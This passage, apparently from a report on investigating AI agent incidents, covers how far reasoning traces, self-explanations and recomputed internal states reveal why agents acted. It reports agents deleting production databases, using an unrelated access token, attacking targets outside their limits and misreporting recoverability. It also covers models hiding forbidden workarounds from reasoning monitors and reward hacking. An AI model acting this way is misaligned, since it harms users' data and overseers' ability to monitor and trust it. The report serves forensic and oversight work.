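METR found three runs that plausibly failed this standard among 21,272 with clues that needed reasoning. It also used another model to read the reasoning, without seeing the clue, and detect whether there had been one. This detector caught 99.3% of the runs that used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that didn't. Even for the simplest clues, it caught about 99%.

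These results are impressive, though METR had to tell the models emphatically to use the clues, which may have made them mention the clues more often. The detector was also set up to look for a known kind of cheating, and an investigator often doesn't know what to look for. METR says that simpler behaviour, such as acting slightly differently during a test or letting a job applicant's race influence a decision, might leave no trace in the reasoning.

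The attack on Hugging Face took days of planning and coordination, so METR's argument probably applies to much of what those agents wrote. It applies much less to a single destructive command. An agent may need a lot of reasoning to find a production database and get access to it, but deleting it is then easy.

### What training does to the reasoning

A developer who sees a model reasoning about how to cheat may want to penalise that reasoning in training. Korbak and colleagues, citing Baker and colleagues (2025), warn of the risk that training the reasoning directly makes it a less faithful account of how the model reaches its decisions. METR describes research in which such training drove the unwanted behaviour "underground", so that it still occurred but was harder to detect. For an investigator, this is worse than having no reasoning, because the transcript now contains an innocent explanation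 of the behaviour.

Training can have this effect even if nobody penalises the reasoning. Rewarding short reasoning may remove important steps. Korbak and colleagues also point out that the same model writes both the reasoning and the answer, so training the answer to please people may change the reasoning too. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites a study in which rewarding only correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without hurting accuracy. Young reports that in experiments by Chen and colleagues, models that learned in training to exploit a hint disclosed it less than 2% of the time.

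On 3 September 2026, OpenAI's *Safety overview* reported that the company's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and less likely to put incriminating information in its reasoning. Monitorability means how well an observer, usually another model, can work out from a model's reasoning what it did or what influenced it.

OpenAI stresses that its findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. But its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) also reports a decline in ordinary tests, which had no such instruction and are closer to most incidents. The decline occurred mainly because Astra's reasoning was shorter and more often empty or nearly empty. In several tests, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared reasoning of similar length from the two models.

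Astra did worse in two tests, even with longer reasoning. In one, OpenAI added a patient's opinion to health questions. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning contained what looked like an independent justification, although it mentioned the opinion in its final answers more often than Sol did. In the other, a coding test, Astra tended to describe a forbidden workaround as ordinary tidying of the code, while Sol more openly called it a way around the restriction. OpenAI doesn't regard this as clear evidence of deliberate concealment, but an investigator who searched for words like "bypass" would find fewer matches in Astra's transcripts.

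Astra can also do much more without written reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) suggest that the length of task it can manage this way may have grown about tenfold. This weakens METR's argument for newer models, because that argument depends on tasks that are too hard to do without writing.

OpenAI is still investigating why Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning. It is fairly confident that direct grading of the reasoning wasn't a significant cause, and quite confident that the model's architecture isn't responsible. The architecture is still controversial. It has a looped design, which passes information through the same layers repeatedly, so more computation can happen between one written token and the next. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried mainly that other companies would copy the design and take it further, until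 nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged the company to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

### What a mention proves and what silence proves

Reasoning that explicitly discusses a harmful act is strong evidence that the model considered it. If the reasoning doesn't mention a factor, that is usually thought to be weak evidence that the factor played no part. Both claims need some qualification.

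How much silence proves depends on the disclosure rate. Suppose an investigator thinks it equally likely that a factor did or didn't influence an act, and that the model mentions an influential factor with probability d. Suppose too that it never mentions a factor that had no influence, which makes silence as informative as it can be. If the reasoning doesn't mention the factor, the probability that it was an influence is

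(1 − d) / (2 − d).

At the 25% disclosure rate that Chen and colleagues found for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, silence lowers the probability of influence from 50% to only about 43%. At the 89.9% rate that Young found for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, it lowers the probability to about 9%, which makes silence fairly good evidence against the influence. So silence can be informative if the model usually discloses that kind of influence.

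An investigator rarely knows the value of d, because the published rates come mostly from exam questions and vary with both the model and the kind of factor. Young cites a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model that omits a factor may also give a false explanation in its place. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) uses the term "implicit reward hacking" for cases where a model exploits a loophole while its reasoning presents a plausible but fabricated route to the answer.

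The system card reports that AISI gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulation where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. In a subset of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce violations, Astra always considered in its reasoning what the exercise allowed, but it often attacked targets outside those limits. An investigator could use the written reasoning from one of those runs to rule out the explanation that Astra had never thought about the limits.

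The reasoning was less helpful in explaining why Astra went ahead. Astra often wrote that the environment might be simulated, and AISI couldn't say how much this influenced what the model did. If Astra attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be weaker evidence about how it behaves in the real world. But AISI also notes that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before they acted outside their limits. OpenAI has the same difficulty when it uses a model to judge whether thoughts about being tested led to an action, and it concedes that the judgement is "necessarily not causal".

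An instruction in the context can also shape the reasoning. OpenAI asked Astra a question about a historical official and told it to think about anything else while reasoning. Astra's reasoning described sunlight on a wooden desk and a ceramic mug, but its answer was correct. In a wider test of instructions about how to reason, Astra followed them in 60.9% of cases where its reasoning was about 1,000 tokens long, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. These results don't prove that Astra's reasoning is uninformative in ordinary use. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) compared 12 models and found that the relationship between control over reasoning and monitorability depended on the type of control and the type of test. Before relying on a passage of reasoning, investigators should check whether anything in the context told the agent how to think.

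Nobody kept the reasoning in the database example, but suppose the company found a copy for step 31. If the agent had written that the database was production and that deleting it would get the tests to pass, it would be very hard to argue that it mistook production for staging. If it had written that it was resetting the staging database, that would support the mix-up explanation, but less strongly, because a model can write an innocent reason for something it does for a different reason. If the reasoning didn't mention a clean-up instruction, the company would learn little about whether the agent had obeyed one. With a model like Astra, the reasoning for such a simple command might well be empty.

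### When only a summary survives

An investigator outside the company that runs the model will often have at best another model's summary of the reasoning. The studies described here test the raw reasoning or the final answer, so their disclosure rates don't apply to summaries.

The closest evidence concerns what an investigator loses when only the final answer survives. In *Lie to Me*, Young found words related to the hint in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93% and zero. A summary of the reasoning should preserve more than the final answer does, since its author has read the reasoning, but it may still omit the important part. GPT-5.6 Sol glossed over a deception at Hugging Face even though it had the transcript.

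A factor's absence from a summary is therefore even weaker evidence that it had no influence than its absence from the original reasoning. If an influential factor appears in the original with probability d (the disclosure rate) and the summariser keeps it with probability k, it appears in the summary with probability d × k. If d is 70% and k is 50% (the value of k is invented), that probability is 35%.

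A summary also loses the exact wording. An investigator who reads "the agent decided to reset the database" can't tell whether the agent wrote confidently that this was the staging database or spent a paragraph worrying about whether it was. They also can't count how often the agent returned to a doubt, or search for a phrase it used at an earlier step.

Even professional evaluators sometimes can't see a model's original reasoning. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had access to Astra's reasoning for two days but had no access to GPT-5.6 Sol's. So when it measured how often Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested, it had to use the older GPT-5.5 for comparison.

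A summary can still provide a good lead. If, according to the summary, the agent recognised the production server, the company should ask the provider to preserve the original reasoning, and should check the exact words before concluding what the agent knew.

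## Asking the agent why it did it

When the agent's reasoning is missing, or only a summary of it remains, the obvious next step is to ask the agent why it acted. Agents tend to answer readily, and they can sound like contrite employees. How much an answer reveals about the act depends on how the model produces it.

The harness adds the investigator's question to the end of the context, and the model writes an answer token by token, just as it wrote the command that did the damage. The system never stored a reason for the command, so the model can't look one up. The model also doesn't change during a run, so its only record of the earlier steps is the context. A fresh copy of the same model, given the same context, is therefore as well placed to explain the command as the agent that issued it.

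The text and the model have to be the same as when the agent acted. If the harness has since shortened the history, the agent being questioned has less information than the agent that acted. If the provider has replaced the model, the investigator is asking one model to comment on another model's transcript.

### What a model could know about its earlier computation

Sarkar (2024) argues that an explanation can't reflect how the model arrived at an earlier output if the model has no access to that process when it writes the explanation. But the model does have some access. To answer a question about step 31, it has to process the whole transcript, either recomputing its internal states for the earlier tokens or reusing saved ones. In a standard model, each layer can use the earlier tokens' states from the same depth while the model writes its answer. If the model represented the server as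 production just before it issued the command, that representation may be present again when the question arrives.

The scores that decided the command are harder for the model to recover, because they come from the last layer and no later step reads from that layer. The model would have to infer them from states in earlier layers. Only the chosen token remains from the random draw. If the provider has removed the written reasoning that came before the command, the model also computes somewhat different states for the command than it did when it acted.

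Even when the information is available, the model may not use it. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) shows that a model can report a choice it never made. Two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, were given ten numbered options and told to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". At that point, each model's runs all contained the same text and therefore had the same internal states, so they could not hold different choices. When Shkolnikov later asked which option the model had chosen, the answers were spread across all ten.

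In another version, Shkolnikov let the software draw an option at random from the model's probabilities and left the result in the history. The models stood by the drawn option in about 99% of cases, and their explanations fitted whichever option it was. When the context had stated a reason in advance, the models gave that reason. So they could accurately report a reason that was already written down, but an investigator could have read the same reason in the transcript.

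A secret number is an extreme case, because there was nothing to know. An agent that deletes a database may have had a reason represented in its internal states, but the experiment shows that a fluent answer is not evidence that such a reason existed.

### Two agents that confessed

In July 2025, an agent made by Replit, whose platform writes software on request, deleted software investor Jason Lemkin's production database during a freeze on changes. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, when Lemkin pressed the agent, it wrote that it had made "a catastrophic error in judgment" and had "panicked". Analytics India Magazine reports that the agent said it panicked when it saw an empty database and assumed its change would be safe.

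The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, according to his posts quoted in LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue*. But the rollback worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted production data while working in development. That supports the agent's account of what it did, but not its explanation that it panicked. Tool logs don't record panic, and people commonly use the word when they describe such accidents. The agent's claim that the data couldn't be recovered was easier to check, and it was wrong. Analytics India Magazine had reported that the agent's "own logs" confirmed an irreversible deletion, but the data was recoverable, so the "logs" were probably just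 the agent's answers.

A second, longer confession appears in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* by Crane, the founder of PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental businesses. Crane reports that on 24 April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 was working in staging when it ran into a credential mismatch. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, the company's hosting provider. When Crane asked why, the agent listed its failings, including "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presented the reply as "the agent on the record, in writing".

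Railway published its own account, by Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which makes it possible to check parts of the confession:

| What the agent wrote | What the other evidence shows |
|---|---|
| It deleted a database volume | Crane and Abdelwahab both reproduce the command, and Abdelwahab says it deleted a production volume |
| Nobody had asked it to | Crane agrees, and the user's messages in the transcript could confirm it |
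| It broke an explicit rule | Crane says the rule is consistent with the agent's instructions, but as quoted it covers only destructive git commands (git manages versions of code), and this wasn't one |
| It hadn't read Railway's documentation | A full tool log would show which pages it opened |
| It guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | The command gives the volume's identifier and names no environment, so it fits this guess and also fits the agent knowing better |

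Anyone who read the transcript could have made the well-supported claims. The claim about the guess matters most for explaining the act, and it has the least support. It could easily be true. Abdelwahab writes that agents often misunderstand the difference between production and staging, but that is a general remark.

The confession may also have influenced accounts of the incident. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database”* warns that some of the details came from the chatbot. Crane says the agent deleted the volume to "fix" the credential mismatch, and the confession gives the same motive, also using the word "fix". It isn't clear whether Crane got this motive from the agent's work before the deletion or from its answer afterwards.

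The Daily WTF's *Empty Pockets* argues that a language model can't explain its reasoning or confess to anything. That is probably too strong as a general claim, but it's a fair objection to treating the agent's confession as testimony. Models also confess to things they haven't done. The Intercept (2026) describes how Heaton, of the Quattrone Center for the Fair Administration of Justice, used interrogation techniques to get ChatGPT to confess to hacking his email and texting his contacts, which it had no means of doing.

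### How people explain their own choices

People also give false explanations for their own choices, and psychologists have studied this for decades. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) summarises two of the best-known experiments. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) asked people to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position, and they explained their choice by differences that didn't exist. Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose between two faces, then secretly swapped the chosen face for the other one. People noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they hadn't made, an effect psychologists call choice blindness.

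Wu repeated the trick with 50 people who were comparing answers written by AI. In a fifth of the trials, the next page showed the rejected answer as the one they had selected and asked them to justify it. They missed 91% of the swaps. One person had chosen a reasonable explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star. Shown the other answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, the same person praised it as "specific and accurate". (Some justifications did match the original choice even though the person hadn't reported a swap, so a trace of the real reason can survive.)

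Wu then tested fifteen language models. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu then calmly told the model that it had preferred the other answer and asked it to elaborate. Nine models accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, while the other six accepted it between 4.1% and 33% of the time.

The nine could still see their original answer, so they may have just read it. To test this, Wu had the models give only their choice, with no explanation. DeepSeek-R1 then accepted the false claim 51.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Three other models also became significantly worse, while six stayed nearly perfect, perhaps by rereading the two answers and working out which they would prefer. In a separate test, Wu reported the model's choice correctly but pressed it to change its mind. The median model did so 91.4% of the time.

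An investigator should word questions carefully, because a model that gives way easily may also accept whatever a question assumes. "Why did you ignore the production warning?" assumes that there was a warning and that the agent ignored it. "Why did you run the command at step 31?" assumes only that the agent ran that command.

An agent's account of an act may also depend partly on whether the context labels the act as the agent's own. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* (2025) reports that a model tended to stick to an earlier answer when that answer appeared as its own. The tendency largely disappeared when the researchers attributed the answer to a different model.

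### Whether models can examine their own states

Researchers can sometimes compare a model's account with what it computed. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced how a Claude model added two numbers and found that it combined a rough estimate of the total with a calculation of the last digit. When asked how it got the answer, the model described the standard method of adding the columns and carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from people who add that way.

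Models may still know something about themselves that an outside observer doesn't. Lindsey (2026) reviews the dispute in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*. Binder and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict their own behaviour in hypothetical situations and found that they did it better than other models trained to predict the same behaviour. The researchers took this as a sign of privileged access. Song and colleagues countered that models are good at predicting any model similar to them, and that each model is most similar to itself. Laine and colleagues asked models to predict which of two equally applicable rules they would follow, which is closer to an investigator's question. The models did only slightly better than chance.

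Lindsey's own experiments change a model's internal states directly, so that the right answer is known. In the main one:

1. The researcher records the pattern of activity that goes with a concept, such as "dust".
2. A prompt tells the model that someone may inject a "thought" into its processing, and asks whether it detects one.
3. On some trials, the researcher adds the recorded pattern to the model's internal states while it answers.
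4. The trial counts as a success if the model reports an injected thought and identifies it correctly, and does so before it has written the word itself.

Without the last condition, a model could notice that it kept writing about dust and infer the injection from its own text. At the best settings, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. Without an injection, it and the other production models made no false reports in 100 trials. This is good evidence of some access to internal states, because a model that was only guessing would sometimes report a thought that wasn't there.

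But the prompt had told the model what to look for. When Lindsey asked just "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", only 2 of 50 responses suggested that the model had noticed the injected concept. Lindsey also warns that even in successful trials, the rest of the answer, such as a description of how the thought felt, may be invented.

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to asking an agent about its action. The model read a sentence and had to say what word came to mind, but the researcher filled in its reply with an unrelated word, such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically called it an accident. Lindsey then repeated the test, injecting the concept of bread into the model's states at the earlier sentence. This time the model tended to accept the word as intended, and it made up a reason for having thought of bread. Injecting the concept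 after the reply didn't have this effect.

So the model seems to use its earlier states when it judges whether an output was its own. Investigators would want this kind of access. Of the models tested, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly. But the explanation the model gave with its judgement was still false, because the researcher had caused the output.

A follow-up, *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), suggests that models may have more access to their internal states than their answers show. The researchers injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and asked about them afterwards. The model normally denied that anything had happened, although its internal states contained clear signs of detection that faded in the last layers. When the researchers gave it a document arguing that AI introspection is possible,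 its detection rate rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false reports rose by 0.6 percentage points.

The model was still poor at identifying which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the document, its answers carried 1.05 bits of information about the concept, up from 0.61 without it. Perfect identification of nine equally likely concepts would give about 3.2 bits.

A single document can change a model's answer a lot, which is a problem for an investigator because a denial may mean only that nobody prompted the model in the right way. All these experiments also use single concepts that were artificially strengthened. The models usually failed to notice the concept "dust", even though noticing it is much easier than reporting which of several considerations led to a command.

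### Inserting the act into another transcript

The experiment with the planted word suggests a control for the database example. The company can put the same deletion into a transcript where the agent didn't choose it, and then ask why:

1. Take the surviving context up to and including the deletion, add the question "Why did you run the last command?", and collect 100 answers from separate copies of the model.
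2. Take another session on a similar task, in which the agent repaired the tests without touching a database. Run the model from that point often enough to be fairly sure that it hardly ever deletes anything there.
3. Write the deletion command and its exit code into this second context as if the agent had issued it, ask the same question, and collect another 100 answers.
4. Have somebody who doesn't know which context an answer came from sort all 200 by the reason they give.

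The company can't simply type the deletion into the original context in place of the agent's own command, because the text would be identical and the model would give the same answers, apart from chance.

Suppose 70 of the 100 original answers say "I thought this was staging", and 68 of the 100 answers about the inserted deletion say the same. (These numbers are invented, and a difference of two is well within chance.) The agent in the second context never mistook anything for staging, because it never chose to delete anything. The odds that the mix-up really occurred should change by the factor

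P(this answer, if there was a mix-up) / P(this answer, if there wasn't).

We can estimate the denominator from the inserted deletion. If the agent gives the answer about equally often either way, the factor is close to 1 and the confession is almost no evidence about the original choice, however detailed it is.

If the figures were 60 and 20, the factor could be as high as 3, which would raise a 50% probability of a mix-up to 75%. But the two contexts contain different text, and the model may have picked up the idea of a mix-up from something in the original that any reader could notice. To check this, the company could give the original transcript to an unrelated model and present the deletion as that model's own act. If the unrelated model gives the same explanation just as often, the company need not assume that the agent had private knowledge of its reasons.

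The agent might also disown the inserted deletion, as Claude disowned "bread", while accepting responsibility for the original. That would be mild evidence that the original command fitted what the model was computing beforehand, though it wouldn't show the motive behind it. Such reactions are worth scoring separately from the reasons the agent gives. *Sleight of Word Benchmark* (2026), which tests whether models notice a swapped word in their own replies, similarly distinguishes remarking that a word is odd from stating that someone replaced it.

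Shkolnikov's results give some reason to expect the two sets of answers to look alike, since the models in that study explained whatever choice they found in the history. But a random option from a list is easy to defend, and a model may be more likely to object to a sudden deletion in the middle of routine work because it is more out of character.

### Using the answers

A self-explanation is useful when it gives the company something to check, as the PocketOS confession does. If the agent guessed that the volume belonged to staging, earlier output may have shown the identifier in a way that suggested this. If it never opened Railway's documentation, the tool log should contain no such request. Lemkin would have lost his data if he had accepted his agent's claim that a rollback was impossible without checking it.

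An agent can also help recover lost text. If the session in which the agent deleted the database is still open, its context may contain text missing from the logs, such as the file from step 12. The company should save as much of the session as it can before asking anything, because each question adds to the context and may cause the harness to shorten it. The company can then ask the agent to copy the file word for word. Copying text that is still in the context depends much less on introspection than explaining a motive does. A model can still invent text, so the company should compare the copy with a backup if it has one.

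Training may make self-explanations more reliable. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* describes rewarding a model for a structured, evidence-backed report on whether it followed its instructions. OpenAI says early results hold even when the model gave its original answer without written reasoning. An investigator could use such a report to learn which rule the agent broke, which is easier to verify than why the agent broke it. Karvonen and colleagues have also trained models to predict how an edit to the prompt would change their own behaviour.

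If the agent in the database example answered that it had obeyed a clean-up instruction, the company should ask several separate copies where the instruction was and what it said. If they all name the same file, the company can check it, though the copies may agree only because they have all read the same text. If each copy names a different file, at least some of them are making it up.

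## Recomputing the internal states from the recorded text

An investigator who has the exact text and model can run the text through the model again and get nearly the same internal states as those the server discarded. The agent doesn't have to act again or answer questions, so it has no chance to invent reasons. The hard parts are getting the exact text and working out what the states mean.

### Why the states can be recovered

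Most current language models are transformers, which turn each token into a list of numbers and revise that list layer by layer. If h(l, t) is the state at layer l for the token in position t, then

h(l, t) = f_l( h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t) ).

The model's weights, the numbers set during training, determine the function f_l, and the states at layer 0 depend only on the tokens. So the weights and the tokens up to position t determine every state at that position. The software uses randomness only to draw the next token, and the transcript records that token.

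During the run, the model had to generate its tokens one at a time because each depended on the ones before it. In a recomputation, all the tokens already exist, so the model can process them together in one pass. *INTELLECT-2* (2025), which describes a model trained on many computers that the organisers didn't control, reports that checking text this way can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

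Storing the states would make recomputation unnecessary, but they take up a lot of space. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) estimates that for 100,000 queries of 4,096 tokens each, the last layer's states in a 70-billion-parameter model would fill 6.7 terabytes. The tokens would fit in about two gigabytes.

Recomputation also recovers the scores used to draw each token, which the transcript usually lacks. Suppose the deletion command is twenty tokens long, the first token had a probability of 2%, and each of the others had a probability of 98%. The probability of the whole command was then 0.02 × 0.98¹⁹, or about 1.4%. The agent could also have deleted the database with a differently worded command, so the chance of a deletion at that step was at least 1.4%.

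The scores can also expose faulty software. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) mentions a bug in Anthropic's service that kept the most likely tokens from being drawn for weeks. The model sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English prompts. If a bug like that had produced the deletion command, a recomputation on working software would show that the model strongly favoured another token.

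### What has to match

The investigator needs the tokens the model received, including the standing instructions and any hidden reasoning that was in the context at that step. The transcript may not contain all of this even when the model's weights are public. Karvonen and colleagues tested five companies that served the same open-weight model, Llama 3.1 8B. Two of them wrapped each customer's message in an older template with an older system prompt, which the customer's own logs wouldn't show. The older template and prompt probably explain much of why those two companies' output differed from the reference.

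The same text can also be split into different tokens. An agent might write "database" as two tokens, "data" and "base". If the harness stores only the text and converts it back to tokens at the next step, the model may read "database" as a single token. *T1* (2026), a report on training agents to use a command line, keeps the tokens the model produced and leaves any reconverted copy out of the training data. An investigator would ideally have the token IDs for every call to the model.

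If the harness replaced old turns with a summary, the recomputation has to use that summary, which only OpenAI can decrypt in the case of Codex. For images, the investigator needs the original file and the same processing software, because the model receives numbers that the software computes from the picture, often after resizing it.

The weights and any adapters must be the same versions the agent used. Adapters are small sets of extra weights that customise a model for a customer or task. The numerical precision must also match, because providers often store weights with fewer digits to save money.

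For a closed model, only the company that holds the weights can recompute the internal states, and it may not keep the weights available. Wijk and colleagues had the raw reasoning from the attack on Hugging Face but couldn't recompute the states because OpenAI had encrypted the main model.

### How close a recomputation comes

Even when everything matches, the recomputed numbers usually differ slightly from the originals, because a recomputation tends to add numbers in a different order, which changes the rounding. Thinking Machines gives an example in which software handles tokens in blocks of 32. If a run has 80 tokens in storage and 48 new ones, and the software treats the two groups separately, it needs three blocks for the first group and two for the second. A fresh pass over all 128 tokens needs only four blocks, so it groups the additions differently.

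The fix that made all 1,000 answers about Feynman identical would also make a recomputation exact, but only on the same hardware and software versions. The agent's original server would have had to use the fix too, and most servers don't. In one test it raised the running time from 26 seconds to 42 seconds.

Rounding does less harm in a recomputation than it did in the test that produced 80 different texts about Feynman. The text is already fixed, so a rounding error can't change a token and thereby alter everything after it, as happened in that test. Ong and colleagues found that the errors grew over a long text, but only moderately.

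The TOPLOC method lets customers check that a provider is running the model it advertises. Every 32 tokens, the provider saves a fingerprint of the 128 largest values in the last layer's state. A checker then recomputes the states from the text and compares them with the fingerprints. Computers store each value as a fraction multiplied by a power of two, and the main test counts how many of the 128 values have a different power of two when recomputed.

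| What changed between the two computations | Mismatches out of 128 |
|---|---|
| The type or number of chips, or the code for one part of the computation | At most 28 |
| An added instruction to praise tacos | At least 67 |
| An added instruction to avoid homelessness and poverty | At least 74 |
| An added instruction to advertise a vitamin supplement | At least 95 |
| A different model | At least 125 |

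The 28 is a worst case. In another of their tests, covering 2,000 texts, 99.5% of the largest 128 values in the state matched, as did 91.5% of all 4,096. The smallest values were the least stable, which could matter if an investigator's tool relies on them.

A missing instruction distorts the recomputed states far more than a change of hardware does. But Ong and colleagues warn that minor changes to a prompt, or slight updates to the weights, are much harder to detect. This is a problem for investigators because the disputed text may be a single word, such as "staging" where the original had "production".

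DiFR can check the tokens instead of the states. The software adds random noise to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total, so anyone who knows the random seed can generate the same noise and repeat the choice. For two models with 8 billion parameters, Karvonen and colleagues got the same token about 99% of the time, whichever chips and software had produced the original text. When the original run had used weights compressed to 4 bits, agreement fell to 92%. This drop is bigger than it looks because 76 to 79% of the tokens agreed even with the wrong seed, since most tokens are so predictable that the noise rarely changes which one is picked.

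Matching states don't show that a transcript is genuine. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a dishonest provider could write any text, compute the states for it, and pass the check. The same applies to forged tool results like those in OpenAI's transcripts. If the forged result was in the agent's context when it continued, the recomputation should include it, but if somebody changed the record afterwards, the recomputation gives the states of a run that never happened.

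### Models that route tokens to experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. In many of their layers, a component called the router scores a set of smaller networks, the experts, and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts are almost tied for the last spot among those chosen, a rounding error can change which one processes the token.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, had Qwen3-30B-A3B answer 2,048 maths problems in one program, then passed the same text through the same model in another program built for training. About 10% of the routers' choices differed between the two runs, and 94% of tokens took a different route in at least one layer.

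The effect on the output was much smaller. Ma and colleagues measured it with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. It averaged about 0.0015 for this model and 0.00064 for an ordinary model, which has no router. But some individual errors were large, and tokens whose probability more than doubled or halved were about ten times as common in the mixture of experts as in the ordinary model.

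Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, found a similar pattern. Rounding could explain the differences in an ordinary model, but in a mixture of experts there were also rare, very large ones, and these grew as the two programs disagreed about experts in more layers. They measured each difference as a shift in log-odds,

ε = ln( p / (1 − p) ) − ln( q / (1 − q) ),

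where p and q are the probabilities that the two programs give to the same token. The typical size of ε hardly depended on how confident the model was, but its effect on the probability does. A shift of 1 turns 99% into 99.6%, which changes nothing for an investigator. It turns the 2% for the first token of the deletion command into 5%. Recomputed probabilities are therefore least reliable, in relative terms, for surprising tokens, which are often the ones an investigator cares about.

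An operator can reduce the problem by logging which experts the model chose. *Miles v0.1* (2026) describes training software that can make the server return this record along with the tokens. When Ma and colleagues forced the second program to use the recorded experts, the divergence halved to 0.00075, close to the figure for the ordinary model. *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller gain, a 38% cut in a different measure of mismatch. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that the states may still differ when the same experts are used.

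These comparisons used two different programs, and an investigator who has the original serving software should do better. In the DiFR tests, the same mixture-of-experts model matched almost every token on an identical setup, 97 to 98% on other setups with the same software, and 95% with a different software library. But Karvonen and colleagues note that in some of these models each expert can accept only a limited number of tokens at once, so a token's route may depend on other customers' requests. An investigator would then need a record of the route, because the agent's text alone isn't enough to reconstruct it.

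### The missing steps in the database example

Every state from step 20 onwards may depend on the lost text of the earlier steps, so the company has to put something in place of that text before it can compute the states at step 31.

Suppose the company writes two versions of steps 1 to 19, one in which the file from step 12 tells agents to remove old databases and another in which the file lists colour settings for a website. Both versions run without an error and produce a complete set of states. With the first version, a tool that reads the states might well find the idea of a clean-up instruction at step 31, but only because the company put it there, so the finding would not be evidence of what the agent read.

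The missing reasoning causes the same problem. If the agent wrote three paragraphs of reasoning before it issued the deletion command, recomputing without them gives the internal states of a model that went straight from the last tool result to the command.

If the provider had stored fingerprints of the internal states during the run, the company could use them to test its guesses about the missing text. TOPLOC, a method for making such fingerprints, needs only 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. A guess that left out a whole instruction would probably fail the comparison, but one with slightly wrong wording might pass.

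Without fingerprints, the company can ask which version makes the surviving text more likely. It would recompute the probability of everything the agent wrote from step 20 up to the deletion, once for each version. The odds between the two versions then change by the factor

P(surviving output, given version A) / P(surviving output, given version B).

The company should leave the deletion out of this calculation, because the deletion is why it suspected an instruction. Even then, a version may score best for an irrelevant reason, such as matching the agent's writing style more closely. The calculation also compares only the versions that somebody thought to write, and the true text may be unlike any of them.

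### What the recovered states can show

Suppose a backup contains the lost steps and the reasoning, and the provider recomputes the states exactly. The states are still long lists of numbers that need interpreting, and researchers have several tools for this.

A probe is a small classifier. To build one for this case, the provider could collect the model's states from many texts about production servers and many about staging servers, train the probe to tell the two groups apart, and apply it to the states from step 31. A sparse autoencoder can be trained without choosing a question in advance. It breaks a state down into a short list of active "features" from a large learned set, and each feature usually comes with a description such as "database commands".

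Two newer tools describe internal states in ordinary language. An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's states, so an investigator could ask it which server the agent thought it was using. A natural-language autoencoder writes a free-form description of a state.

If the probe strongly indicates "production" at the moment of the command, this counts against the explanation that the agent mistook production for staging, but doesn't refute it. If a tool result at step 27 contained the word "production", the model's internal states may contain a trace of the word even if the model didn't connect it to the command. The provider can check how strong the evidence is by trying the probe on runs where it already knows whether the agent knew which server it was on. To use invented numbers, if the probe indicates "production" in 95% of runs where the agent knew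 and 60% of runs where it was confused, the reading raises a 50% probability that the agent knew to only about 61%.

The probe also can't distinguish between the other two explanations. An agent that obeyed a clean-up instruction and an agent that went ahead against the company's wishes might both have represented the server as production. A second probe, for clean-up instructions, would have the same weakness, because an agent can represent an instruction accurately and still delete the database for some other reason.

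The newer tools have this limitation as well. In their study of unexpected behaviour on ordinary prompts, Karvonen and colleagues looked at cases where they had confirmed that a particular feature of the prompt drove the behaviour. The tools' output almost always described both the feature and the behaviour. But the natural-language autoencoder explicitly connected them, in the form "X causes Y", in only 0.6% of cases. The reader had to infer the cause from the two ideas appearing near each other. (None of the three tools that the researchers tried helped a model predict which changes to a prompt would alter the behaviour.)

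Showing that a state caused the act requires changing the state and checking whether the act changes, as Lindsey did by injecting the concept of bread. This takes a new run of the model and, as with any new run, the result may not apply to the original one.

### Finding planted behaviour

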